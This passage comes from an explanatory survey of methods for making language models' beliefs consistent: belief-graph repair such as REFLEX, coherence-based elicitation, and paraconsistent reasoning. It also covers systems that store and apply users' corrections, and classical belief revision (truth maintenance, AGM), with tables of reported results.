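| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 |

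Jung and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time and measured accuracy on Com2Sense again.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system (two levels, three explanations for each answer) | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 explains without being given an answer to defend | 68.4 |
| Most likely wording at every level, so no variety | 67.2 |
| Random sampling at every level | 72.0 |
| Rules from GPT-3's probabilities, no NLI classifier | 65.6 |
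| One level | 61.3 |
| Three levels | 72.4 |
| One explanation for each answer | 62.4 |
| Ten explanations for each answer | 72.1 |

With one level, the system does no better than a majority vote, so its advantage over voting depends on questioning the explanations. A third level adds nothing, which Jung and colleagues attribute to explanations drifting off topic as the tree deepens. The development set has only 402 questions, so a half-point difference is two questions.

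Removing the NLI classifier lowers the score by 6.9 points, almost half of the 14.4-point gain over standard prompting. As with ConCoRD, much of the gain depends on a model trained on human judgments about pairs of sentences.

The researchers chose their settings on these development questions, which could have inflated the results on them, but accuracy on the 2,779 test questions was 75.0 per cent. Those test questions come in pairs that look alike but have opposite answers. Maieutic prompting answered both questions correctly in 68.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 51.3 per cent for a fine-tuned version of UnifiedQA with 3 billion parameters.

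The system sometimes gave wrong answers even when it had accepted factual explanations. Experts examined 50 questions from CommonsenseQA 2.0 that it had answered wrongly, and judged the accepted explanations entirely factual in 42 per cent of cases. Many of these questions had no clear-cut answer.

### The giraffe and the spider

Maieutic prompting does not prompt GPT-3 to judge whether an explanation implies the answer, so the solver may rely on a rule that GPT-3 would reject. REFLEX includes this check. Kassner and colleagues built it around Entailer, which can write premises and judge whether they are true and whether they imply the conclusion. Their example question is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth.

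1. REFLEX turns the options into two statements and asks the model whether each is true. The model says yes to both, and is more confident about the spider.
2. The model writes premises for each statement. Giraffes give live birth because mammals do and a giraffe is a mammal. Spiders give live birth because rodents do and a spider is a rodent.
3. The model judges each premise, and also judges whether the premises entail the conclusion.
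4. REFLEX writes the negation of each statement, such as "spiders do not give live birth", and the model judges that too. A rule called XOR (exclusive or) links each statement to its negation and penalises the solver unless exactly one of them is true.
5. The model writes premises for the negations and for the earlier premises, up to five levels deep.
6. REFLEX adds two rules about the options. At least one must be true, which the solver can't break, and no more than one should be, which it can break for a penalty.

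The result is a belief graph, a network of statements the model has judged and the rules that connect them. In this graph, the model accepts both that spiders give live birth and that they do not.

The paper gives no confidences for the example, so the weights of the beliefs and the mammal rule below are invented. Suppose "giraffes give live birth" has a weight of 0.64, "spiders give live birth" 0.76 and "spiders do not give live birth" 0.41. The model rejects "giraffes do not give live birth" with a weight of 0.64. It also rejects "a spider is a rodent", so the rodent premises don't support the claim that spiders give live birth. The rule that leads from mammals to giraffes has a weight of 0.71. The penalties are REFLEX's actual settings, 1.10 for breaking an XOR rule and 0.98 for accepting two options.

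| Repair | Cost of relabelled beliefs | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1.10 + 0.98 | 2.08 |
| Reject "spiders do not give live birth" | 0.41 | 0.98 | 1.39 |
| Reject "spiders give live birth" | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Choose the spider and relabel both negations to match | 0.64 + 0.64 + 0.41 | 0.71 | 2.40 |

The repair with the lowest penalty rejects "spiders give live birth" and leaves the giraffe as the answer. Without the extra statements, the solver would have had only the two options and the rule against accepting both, and it would have rejected the giraffe, at a penalty of 0.64 instead of 0.76.

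REFLEX then deletes any rule that still conflicts with the final labels. The rest supports the answer that giraffes give live birth, since mammals do and a giraffe is a mammal.

Real graphs are much larger, averaging more than 350 statements and 80 rules per question. The solver takes less than a millisecond per graph, but each call to the model takes about two seconds. Building a graph therefore takes about ten seconds if the calls run in parallel as far as possible, and several minutes if they run one at a time.

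| Test (number of questions) | Consistency, model alone (%) | Consistency, REFLEX (%) | Accuracy, model alone (%) | Accuracy, REFLEX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

The changes in accuracy amount to about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Accuracy had risen from 78.6 to 81.8 per cent on the questions the researchers used to tune the system, but that gain didn't carry over to these three datasets.

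The rise in consistency was much easier to achieve, because the score counts broken rules in the graphs that the model itself supplied, and the solver's task is to break as few of those rules as it can. Removing the XOR rules lowered consistency the most. On the tuning questions, REFLEX's consistency was 96.1 per cent with all the rules, 90.4 without the XOR rules, 93.8 without the rules from premises to conclusions, and 95.8 without the rules about the options.

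### Why accuracy barely moved

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong.

| Cause | Approximate share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | 30 | It said that people can't survive the loss of a lung, because no rule said that one lung is enough |
| Incorrect belief | 30 | It believed that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water |
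| Incorrect rule | 10 | It inferred that spiders catch prey with trickery because some animals do |
| Ambiguous statement | 10 | It denied that glaciers could "always" provide fresh water, because they melt |
| Several valid answers | 10 | It found good reasons to fill a beach ball with water as well as with oxygen |

A solver can't fix either of the two main causes by itself. It can't add a rule that the model never wrote, and its evidence against a false belief comes from the same model that produced the belief. Repair helps when the model's reasons are right but its conclusion is wrong. In one case, the model answered that heating ice does not leave a puddle, although its stated beliefs included that heating ice melts it and that melting ice results in a puddle. REFLEX corrected the answer. In the river deltas example, the model gave the right answer for wrong reasons, and REFLEX made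 the answer worse. Accuracy stayed flat, which suggests that these gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The multiple-choice format probably hides some of the benefit too. The unaided model picks the option it is most confident in, so it still answers correctly if it accepts both the giraffe and the spider but ranks the giraffe first. Many of the conflicts that REFLEX removed may never have affected an answer.

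ConCoRD and maieutic prompting did improve accuracy, but both used a separate NLI classifier. Maieutic prompting also had a lower baseline, since standard prompting scored only 58.1 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50. REFLEX took its statements, rules and judgments from the same model whose answers it corrected.

Sensible rules can favour a false set of beliefs, as in the swallow example. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) gives an example with statements about where the Dutch parliament sits, where the prime minister lives and which city is the capital of the Netherlands. The method tends to group statements that fit together and separate those that clash. The most coherent choice puts all three in The Hague, but the capital is Amsterdam. The correct set is nearly as coherent, and a small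 change to the weights could make it the most coherent.

### Coherence and rules in newer models

Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with larger models but had not tested this. There seem to be no published reruns of any of the three systems on models from 2025 or 2026, but several recent projects have tested parts of the idea, some with large gains in accuracy.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for true-or-false labels that a model finds easy to predict from one another. Their score for a set of labels is

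score = α × (sum of the log probability of each label, given all the others) − (number of logical conflicts)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The only logical rule for two of their tests was that two different answers to a question can't both be true. They fine-tuned Llama models on the resulting labels and reached 90.9 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 per cent for training on the correct labels.

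Removing the logical rule made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. On a test that compares pairs of chatbot replies, the corresponding rule was essential, because without it the search almost always gave every item the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that the first part of the score matters most. It may capture connections between statements that are too loose for any list of rules to capture.

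In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) repeatedly pick one true-or-false question at random, show the model its current answers to the other questions, and have it answer the chosen question again. Their method uses no written rules or solver.

| Test and model | One claim at a time (%) | One pass, earlier answers visible (%) | Repeated re-answering (%) |
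|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 72.0 | 74.4 |
| TruthfulQA, OLMo-3-32B | 61.0 | 70.6 | 77.6 |
| Checking maths solutions, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| Checking maths solutions, OLMo-3-32B | 60.4 | 80.3 | 86.9 |

The last two columns are for groups of 64 claims. Most of the improvement comes from letting the model see its other answers, and revisiting them adds between 2 and 10 points. Some of the gain may come from the models working out what the task is, since these are base models. A chatbot that already understands the question would gain less this way.

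Methods that rely on coherence can also pick out the wrong feature. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested such methods on political statements that differed in both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, most methods sorted them by leaning instead. The labels were coherent, but they tracked the feature most salient to the model.

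*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation consistent with both the successes and the failures. It argues that choosing coherent behaviour amounts to favouring behaviour to which the pretrained model assigns high probability, and that no better starting point is available in practice. Choosing this way would also favour falsehoods to which the pretrained model assigns high probability.

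Newer models may also be better at supplying the rules. Huntsman and Thomas wrote sets of sentences with known conflicts, such as "the living room is hot" and "the living room is cold and the kitchen is cold", and asked models which sentences support or contradict each other. Models built for reasoning gave promising results from a single prompt. A follow-up, *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), applies the method to transcripts and reports. It builds each graph of these relations several times and takes the median to reduce random errors. However, the conflicts in Huntsman and Thomas's test sentences are explicit, so success on them doesn't show that a model could supply the missing rule about lungs.

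*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) has more direct evidence on repair. It tested models on simple relations among 11 to 51 objects, and none was fully consistent, not even DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini. Two repair methods could recover the correct answers when the errors were sparse. Repair might therefore work better with stronger models, provided that their mistakes about everyday things are also sparse and, unlike the beliefs about river deltas, don't support one another.

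### What a repaired graph explains

Kassner and colleagues describe REFLEX's explanations as faithful, meaning that they accurately represent the reasoning behind an answer. REFLEX takes its answer from the repaired graph, so the graph shows how the language model and the solver together reached it. The researchers make no claim about how the model works internally.

On the question about ice, for example, REFLEX answers that heating ice leaves a puddle, because heating ice melts it and melting ice results in a puddle. This reasoning can't explain the model's own answer, since the model had labeled the conclusion false and will still do so when asked without the solver.

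An explanation can also be faithful to the whole system without identifying what decided the answer. In the giraffe example, the explanation is that giraffes are mammals and mammals give live birth. But if the rule linking those premises to the answer were removed, choosing the spider would still carry a penalty of 1.69, more than the 0.76 for rejecting it. With the invented weights, the model's judgments of the two negated statements decided the answer, and the explanation includes neither.

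Someone who wanted the full reason would have to look at every statement and penalty in the graph. Even then, the graph does not explain the model's yes-or-no judgment that each label starts from. REFLEX makes it easier to find a bad premise, such as the one about reservoirs, but Kassner and colleagues did not test whether the graphs help users.

### Leaving the contradiction in place

Belief repair is based on the assumption that contradictions must be removed. Classical logic gives a good reason to remove them, because any statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose a system accepts both that spiders give live birth and that they do not. From the first belief, it follows that either spiders give live birth or the moon is made of cheese. The second belief rules out the first option, so the system must also accept that the moon is made of cheese.

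Paraconsistent logics restrict the rules of inference so that a contradiction about spiders has no such effect on unrelated beliefs. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, combine one of these logics with judgments from language models. They ask a model whether it can verify each basic statement and, separately, whether it can refute it. The last column of the table gives results for the three larger models they tested (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on answers to short factual questions from the SimpleQA test.

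| Can the model verify it? | Can the model refute it? | Result | Share of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True | 22.8 |
| No | Yes | False | 35.7 |
| Yes | Yes | "Glut", or conflicting evidence | 31.0 |
| No | No | "Gap", or no evidence | 10.6 |

Maieutic prompting uses a similar pair of questions, but if the model contradicts itself on a statement, the method investigates or discards that statement. Allen and colleagues instead record the contradiction and continue reasoning. They also store each judgment so that it can't change during a proof.

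They prove that adding a model's judgments in this way keeps the logic sound and complete. Soundness means that every conclusion the system derives follows from its premises, and completeness means that it can derive every conclusion that follows. Neither property guarantees that the premises are true, so if a model verifies a falsehood and fails to refute it, the system will reason correctly from a false belief.

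The larger models' F1 on SimpleQA was 0.74 with the two questions and 0.66 when the researchers just asked whether each answer was true. But the 0.74 covers only the 58 per cent of cases without a glut or a gap, while the 0.66 covers all of them. A fairer comparison would exclude the same number of difficult cases from the simpler method's score. Asking two questions also took about twice as long.

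Some gluts may come from how the questions are asked rather than from conflicting beliefs. In one set of tests on SimpleQA, GPT models produced gluts 59.0 per cent of the time, Llama models 52.9 per cent and Claude models 19.6 per cent. These differences could arise if some models tend to agree with whatever a prompt asks them to establish.

In the giraffe example, this approach would probably mark "spiders give live birth" as a glut and leave the giraffe as the only uncontested answer. It would leave the claim about spiders undecided. Leaving a claim undecided is more useful when a wrong decision is dangerous, and Allen and colleagues demonstrate this with facts about medicines. They wrote 28 rules, some deliberately false, and 200 facts about particular drugs. The system derived 712 further statements from these, including that Valium is not addictive, and GPT-4o judged them.

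The system found 92 gluts, including conflicts over the claim that opioids are not addictive, which GPT-4o refuted for all 25 opioids in the collection. A classical reasoner that accepted both sides of one of these conflicts could have derived any conclusion. This system kept its other conclusions and listed the 92 gluts for someone to check. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the rules were at fault. With a real collection of medical facts, a person would have to work out in each case whether the rule or the model was wrong.

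## Storing users' corrections

Users can point out a false premise in a model's explanation, but the correction has no lasting effect on a frozen model. A system has to store the correction outside the model, retrieve it when it is relevant, and get the model to use it. Storing the correction is easy, and most failures have occurred in the other two steps.

### Asking the user for a missing rule

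People leave common sense out of their instructions as well as their writing. Someone who asks a phone to wake them early if it snows, because they don't want to be late for work, wants the alarm only if there is enough snow to slow the traffic, and only on a working day. Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning*, collected 160 of these "if, then, because" commands and built a system called CORGI to find the unstated assumptions. The commands include a reason because the assumptions depend on it. If the speaker wanted to see snow for the first time, a flurry would be enough to set off the alarm.

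CORGI contains a theorem prover, a program that looks for a chain of rules leading to a conclusion. It starts from the speaker's goal, finds a rule that would achieve it, and looks for ways to satisfy that rule's conditions. In the snow example, more than two inches of snow causes traffic, traffic lengthens the journey, a longer journey means leaving earlier, and waking earlier makes that possible. The command didn't mention two inches, so CORGI reports that threshold as an assumption. Ordinary provers need phrases to match exactly, but CORGI compares learned numerical representations of them, so "wake me up early" can match "make sure I am awake early".

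CORGI's knowledge base had only 228 hand-written facts and rules, and it asks the user when it has no rule for a goal. One user wanted a reminder to bring an umbrella to stay dry. CORGI asked how it would know that the user was dry, and the user replied, "If I have my umbrella." CORGI then asked how it would know that the user had the umbrella, and the user said it should give the reminder. These answers linked the reminder to the goal, and CORGI added them to its knowledge base.

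Arabshahi and colleagues tested CORGI with 28 people, four of whom already knew the system well. Each person worked through ten commands. The table shows how often CORGI completed its chain of reasoning.

| Version | New users (%) | Experts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring users' answers | 0 | 0 |
| CORGI | 15.6 | 35.0 |
| CORGI with perfect matching of phrases | 21.6 | 45.7 |

Every success depended on the users' answers, but most conversations failed even with perfect matching. Some users misunderstood the question. When CORGI asked how it would know that a home was dry, one user replied that the floor would not be wet, which describes how to check for dryness rather than how to achieve it. Others gave a good answer in a form that CORGI couldn't process. One user explained in a single sentence that a reminder about a water shut-off would let them fill bottles, but CORGI needed the explanation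 in two steps. The experts probably did better because they knew what the prover needed, regardless of how it phrased the question.

The study measured success on the command under discussion, so it doesn't show whether the stored rules would help with later commands. A follow-up system, CLUE, made answering easier by letting users choose between possible explanations. CLUE took its knowledge from COMET, the model trained to write commonsense triples, but *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules* (2021) reports that COMET still lacked knowledge that many commands required.

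### How TeachMe uses a correction

CORGI asks about missing knowledge, but a model can also hold false beliefs. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, which lets users fix both problems.

1. TeachMe turns each possible answer into a statement and uses Entailer to write and check a proof of it. It shows the user the answer with the best proof.
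2. If the answer is wrong, the user looks for the fault. They can mark a premise as false, add a missing fact or reject the step from the premises to the conclusion.
3. TeachMe saves the corrected or added facts as sentences in a memory, then tries the question again.
4. When a new question arrives, a standard search method called BM25 retrieves up to five sentences from the memory. It ranks them by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.
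5. The model reads these sentences along with the question. For each possible answer, TeachMe makes it write one proof that begins with each retrieved sentence, plus one that can begin with anything. The answer with the highest-scoring proof wins.

In one conversation, a user asked whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answered yes, explaining that magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replied that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe used this correction but still answered yes, this time explaining that magnets attract copper. The user saw the false belief in this explanation and corrected it, and TeachMe then gave the right answer. Later, when the user asked about a copper pan, TeachMe retrieved the sentence that a magnet cannot attract copper and answered correctly.

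Starting a proof with a stored sentence doesn't guarantee the sentence will affect the answer. The model still checks the premises and the reasoning, and it may reject the proof or give a higher score to one based on its old belief.

### Results with simulated and real users

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first used a program in place of a human teacher. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program stored the most important fact from a human-written proof of the right answer. The researchers then tested TeachMe on new questions without giving it further help.

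| Test | Model answers directly (%) | TeachMe before teaching (%) | TeachMe after teaching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (OBQA) | 75.2 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| QuaRTz | 74.1 | 73.6 | 75.9 |

Answering through proofs had lowered TeachMe's scores, and part of the gain only made up for that loss. The improvement over asking the model directly was 1.8 points on each test. The program had corrected only the questions TeachMe got wrong, about 30 per cent of the training questions, yet the results were within about a point of those from storing the key fact for every training question.

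The new questions often relied on the same facts as the training questions. The researchers redivided the questions in QuaRTz to create this overlap, which the original version avoids. The results therefore show that a correction can help with another question about the same fact, such as the copper pan question, but they don't show that TeachMe became better at science in general.

Teaching also did more damage than the average scores show. On OBQA, 74 of the 500 test answers changed from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues checked 50 of the improved answers and found that 24 per cent rested on an incoherent proof built from an irrelevant sentence. Those answers were right by luck, and an irrelevant sentence can also make a correct answer wrong.

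Eight people from the researchers' own organisation then took the teacher's role. The researchers chose 31 OBQA questions about five facts that TeachMe struggled with. Each person corrected five of the questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and TeachMe's score on the other 26 rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Across the eight sessions, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. The gain is much larger than in the simulation, probably because the researchers picked topics on which the model was weak and the corrections supplied exactly the facts it needed. With so few questions on hand-picked topics, the result is weak evidence of how much an ordinary user could improve the system.

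One stored sentence, that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, helped TeachMe answer a question about how some birds find locations. But TeachMe also retrieved it for a question about which animal uses gills to breathe water. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, which scored just above penguins. The irrelevant sentence changed the scores slightly, and TeachMe switched its answer to penguins.

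### Corrections that the search missed

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also examined 50 OBQA questions that TeachMe still got wrong after the simulated teaching.

| Cause | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| The needed fact was in the memory, but the search didn't find it | 54 |
| The needed fact wasn't in the memory | 24 |
| TeachMe retrieved the fact but wrote a bad proof or ignored the fact | 12 |
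| TeachMe wrote a good proof but scored another answer higher | 10 |

Searching by shared words works for a magnet and a copper pan, because the question and the stored sentence both mention magnets and copper. It works badly when it takes common sense to connect the two. For example, a question about whether it is safe to put a fork in a toaster shares no important word with "metals conduct electricity". On a separate set of OBQA questions, the needed fact was among the top five results 51 per cent of the time and among the top ten 59 per cent. Retrieving more sentences would therefore have found only a few more of the right ones, while adding many irrelevant ones like the sentence that spoiled the salmon answer.

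The largest memory in these experiments held about 2,000 facts. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues warn that a bigger one could contain conflicts, because a user may be inconsistent, or people may disagree or have different contexts in mind. For example, British pennies made since 1992 are copper-plated steel, which magnets attract, so a British user and an American one could store opposite answers and both be right. TeachMe can't detect such conflicts, and the researchers suggest adding something like BeliefBank's repair methods.

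### Storing clarifications and repairs

*MemPrompt* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) stores users' explanations of what they meant, rather than facts about the world. When a user asked GPT-3 for a word similar to "good", it answered "wood", because it interpreted "similar" as similar in sound. MemPrompt makes GPT-3 output its interpretation of each question, so the user can see the misunderstanding and explain that they want a similar meaning. The system stores the explanation with the question and adds it to the prompt when someone asks a similar question. The user doesn't need to know the right answer, which is an advantage over TeachMe, whose users have to recognise a wrong answer before they can correct it.

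With a simulated user, the share of word-relation questions that GPT-3 interpreted correctly rose from 37 to 98 per cent. That is a much larger gain than TeachMe's, but this task was easier to improve with stored corrections. There were only five kinds of request, and GPT-3 nearly always answered correctly once it had identified which one the user wanted.

On moral judgments about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 34.4 to 45.2 per cent. Finding the right feedback was again hard because similar situations can be described in very different words. For example, filling in a false time sheet and telling one's parents that one is studying while at a party both involve lying to someone in authority. Madaan and colleagues trained a separate model to guess what feedback a new situation would need, then searched the stored feedback for it. With an off-the-shelf search method, accuracy was only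 38.5 per cent.

In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) used feedback to edit a model's finished output. A frozen model wrote plans for everyday activities. In its plan for seeing an alligator, driving to the zoo and getting in the car could happen in either order. A user pointed out that people get in a car before driving. A second model, trained to turn such general advice into specific edits, then put the steps in the right order.

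When this second model, the corrector, received the right feedback directly, it produced exactly the expected edit 38 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent without feedback. To test whether old feedback could fix new plans, Tandon and colleagues altered 72 earlier plans, for example by changing a plan for lifting blinds into one for opening an oven door. The system produced the expected edit for 12 of them when it searched its memory for feedback, compared with 5 without feedback and 16 when it received the right feedback directly. These counts are low partly because the test rejected correct edits that had different wording. On the main test set, the corrector succeeded 3 per cent of the time with irrelevant feedback, which was no better than with no feedback.

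### Current assistants and stored corrections

Search has improved since TeachMe. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations and compared ways of searching a record of those conversations. Average accuracy was 57.1 per cent with BM25, the method TeachMe used, and 77.2 per cent when the system combined BM25 with a search by meaning and GPT-5.2 chose the most useful results. When the memory held the raw text of the conversations, the better search cut retrieval failures from 35.3 to 11.4 per cent of all questions. These failures include cases where the memory lacked the needed detail, so the category is broader than the one behind the 54 per cent in TeachMe's analysis.

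GPT-5-mini rarely failed to use relevant text once the search had found it. But these questions were directly about the conversations, and answering them is easier than recognising that an old correction applies to a new task.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested that ability most directly in *TellOnce*. They collected cases where one person had corrected a coding assistant, for instance by telling it to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models 19 new tasks where the same corrections applied, with 29 points to check.

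| What the model received | Average compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 31.6 |
| Up to five memories found by Mem0, a popular memory system | 42.5 |
| All 29 rules written out in plain language | 55.0 |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0 |
| Relevant rules with explicit conditions, and a program checking compliance | 70.1 |

Even when given all the rules, the models broke almost half of those that applied, so perfect retrieval would not have solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that a model might repeat a rule in its plan and then fail to follow it. The corrections in the diagnostic came from a single user, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users.

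Their system, TellOnce, turns each lasting correction into a rule that states when it applies and what the exceptions are. Where possible, it also writes an automatic check, tries the check on examples, and uses it in later tasks to require a revision if the model has broken the rule. The researchers let simulated users correct each model on some tasks, then tested the model on new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena contains tasks for AI agents in which information changes over time, and the MemoryArena tasks are about planning travel. PGMem is another memory system. The table gives the share of turns in which the model broke at least one of the user's preferences.

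| Model and test | No memory (%) | Mem0 (%) | PGMem (%) | TellOnce (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8 | 83.1 | 73.6 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 39.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8 | 96.1 | 88.1 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5 | 53.6 | 36.5 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2 | 47.5 | 15.6 | 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8 | 33.8 | 32.7 | 14.5 |

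The automatic checks helped most on ClawArena. For GPT-5.6 Sol, giving the model the relevant rules as plain text left a violation rate of 55.5 per cent, and the full system reduced it to 39.2 per cent. In the travel tasks, plain text alone reduced the rate to 14.1 per cent, and the checks made little further difference.

*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) showed that remembering a preference and using it are separate abilities by testing both on the same 1,000 preferences. In the paper's example, an assistant learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then later recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts even though the allergy is in its memory. Even the best of 16 systems acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall when asked. Health-related preferences were among those the systems were least likely to act on. *When Does Memory Help?*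 (2026) reports a similar failure with changing information. In the hardest tasks, the agents had the correct, most recent value in front of them in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30.

Most of this evidence concerns preferences and working methods. The rates may differ for facts, such as that magnets don't attract copper, because a factual correction competes with the model's existing beliefs rather than with its habits and the task at hand.

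### Corrections applied too widely

An assistant can also follow a correction where it no longer applies. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *After the Fix*, gave agents the record of an earlier task, either from a failed attempt or after a user had helped correct it. On one set of insurance and consulting tasks, agents completed 42 per cent of new tasks with no record, 23 per cent with the full record of a failure and 67 per cent with the full corrected record. The corrected records helped because they contained procedures that still applied, such as opening a ticket before acting and closing it afterwards.

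On another set of tasks, from banking, law and consulting, corrected records brought no clear benefit. In one case, a user had approved a calculation that discounted money from the end of the year, but the next request was explicitly for discounting from the middle of the year. The agent worked out both versions and delivered the one the earlier user had approved. It succeeded when it had no record of the earlier task.

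Storing the conditions along with the correction should help, but memory systems often lose them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents had saved. One of them, OpenJarvis, kept the stated limits for only 4 to 11 per cent of the stored proposals that had any. Of the stored proposals that the user had never responded to, the agents recorded 86 to 100 per cent as confirmed.

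Users can be wrong, and a memory can preserve their mistakes, but TeachMe assumes that the teacher knows the right answer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested what happens when an agent saves a user's false claim in its notes and then starts a new task. Telling the agent to edit its notes reduced later failures more than retracting the claim in conversation. With one agent, two rounds of editing cut the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent, although about three quarters of the false claims remained in the notes.

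## Revising what depends on a corrected belief

Suppose a belief store contains the belief that a penny is iron, and a user corrects this to copper. A system that replaces only that entry keeps every conclusion it drew from the old one, including that a magnet will pick up the penny. TeachMe partly avoided this problem by writing a new proof for each question, but a system that stores its conclusions has to work out which ones to withdraw. The table shows what should happen to five linked beliefs in an invented example.

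| Belief | Reasons on record | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A penny is iron | The model's own answer | Goes |
| 2. A magnet will pick up a penny | Belief 1, and magnets attract iron | Goes |
| 3. A magnet on a string can find a penny in long grass | Belief 2 | Goes |
| 4. A penny conducts electricity | Belief 1, and iron conducts; separately, coins are metal and metals conduct | Stays |
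| 5. A penny left outdoors changes colour | Belief 1, and iron rusts; separately, someone once saw a brown penny | Uncertain |

Belief 3 doesn't mention iron, so a search for entries about iron would miss it. Deleting everything about pennies would lose belief 4, which still has a good reason. Belief 5 has lost its main reason, and the remaining one is too weak to show whether the belief is true. The belief happens to be true because copper darkens outdoors.

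A system can withdraw a belief without concluding that it is false. The correction removes the reason for thinking that a magnet will pick up a penny. The conclusion that a magnet won't pick it up follows only if the store also contains the belief that magnets don't attract copper.

### Truth maintenance

In 1979, Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores each belief with the reasons for it. It labels a belief "in" if at least one of its reasons holds and "out" otherwise. When a label changes, the program updates the beliefs that depend on it. If belief 1 goes out, belief 2 has no reason left and goes out too, followed by belief 3. Belief 4 stays in because of its second reason. If the user later turned out to be wrong about copper, putting belief 1 back in would restore beliefs 2 and 3.

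The program has to prevent circular support. Otherwise, two conclusions could support each other and stay believed after their original reason is gone. It has no label for "uncertain", so whoever records the reasons for belief 5 must decide whether one brown penny is enough.

Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Belief 2 holds if the penny is iron, and belief 4 holds if the penny is iron or if coins are metal. The program can then consider an iron penny and a copper one side by side without relabelling anything. But the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption.

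Both programs need a separate program to draw the conclusions and report what it based them on, which language models don't do reliably.

### The AGM conditions

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson set out conditions that any rational change of belief should meet, whatever program carries it out. Their theory is now called AGM, after their initials. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, trace how the earlier programs relate to it.

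AGM describes an agent by the set K of everything it believes, including all the logical consequences. Expansion, K + α, adds a statement α and whatever follows from it, even if the result is inconsistent. Contraction, K − α, gives up α and enough other beliefs that α no longer follows. Revision, K * α, adds α while keeping the set consistent, and combines the other two:

K * α = (K − not α) + α

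To accept that a penny is copper, the agent first gives up the belief that it isn't copper, then adds the new statement. Revision should meet six basic conditions. In these conditions, Cn(X) means everything that follows from X.

| Condition | Formal statement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * α = Cn(K * α) | The agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs |
| Success | α ∈ K * α | The agent accepts the new statement |
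| Inclusion | K * α ⊆ K + α | The agent adds only the new statement and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If not α ∉ K, then K + α ⊆ K * α | If the new statement conflicts with nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | K * α is consistent if α is | A contradiction can come only from the new statement itself |
| Extensionality | If α and β are equivalent, K * α = K * β | The wording of the new statement makes no difference |

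Two further conditions cover statements joined by "and". None of the eight conditions determines which old belief to give up. In an example that Almeida and Casals adapt, someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. They then learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three beliefs would remove the conflict. AGM assumes that the agent can rank its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, but offers little guidance on where the ranking comes from. BeliefBank's solver used the model's confidence for this purpose.

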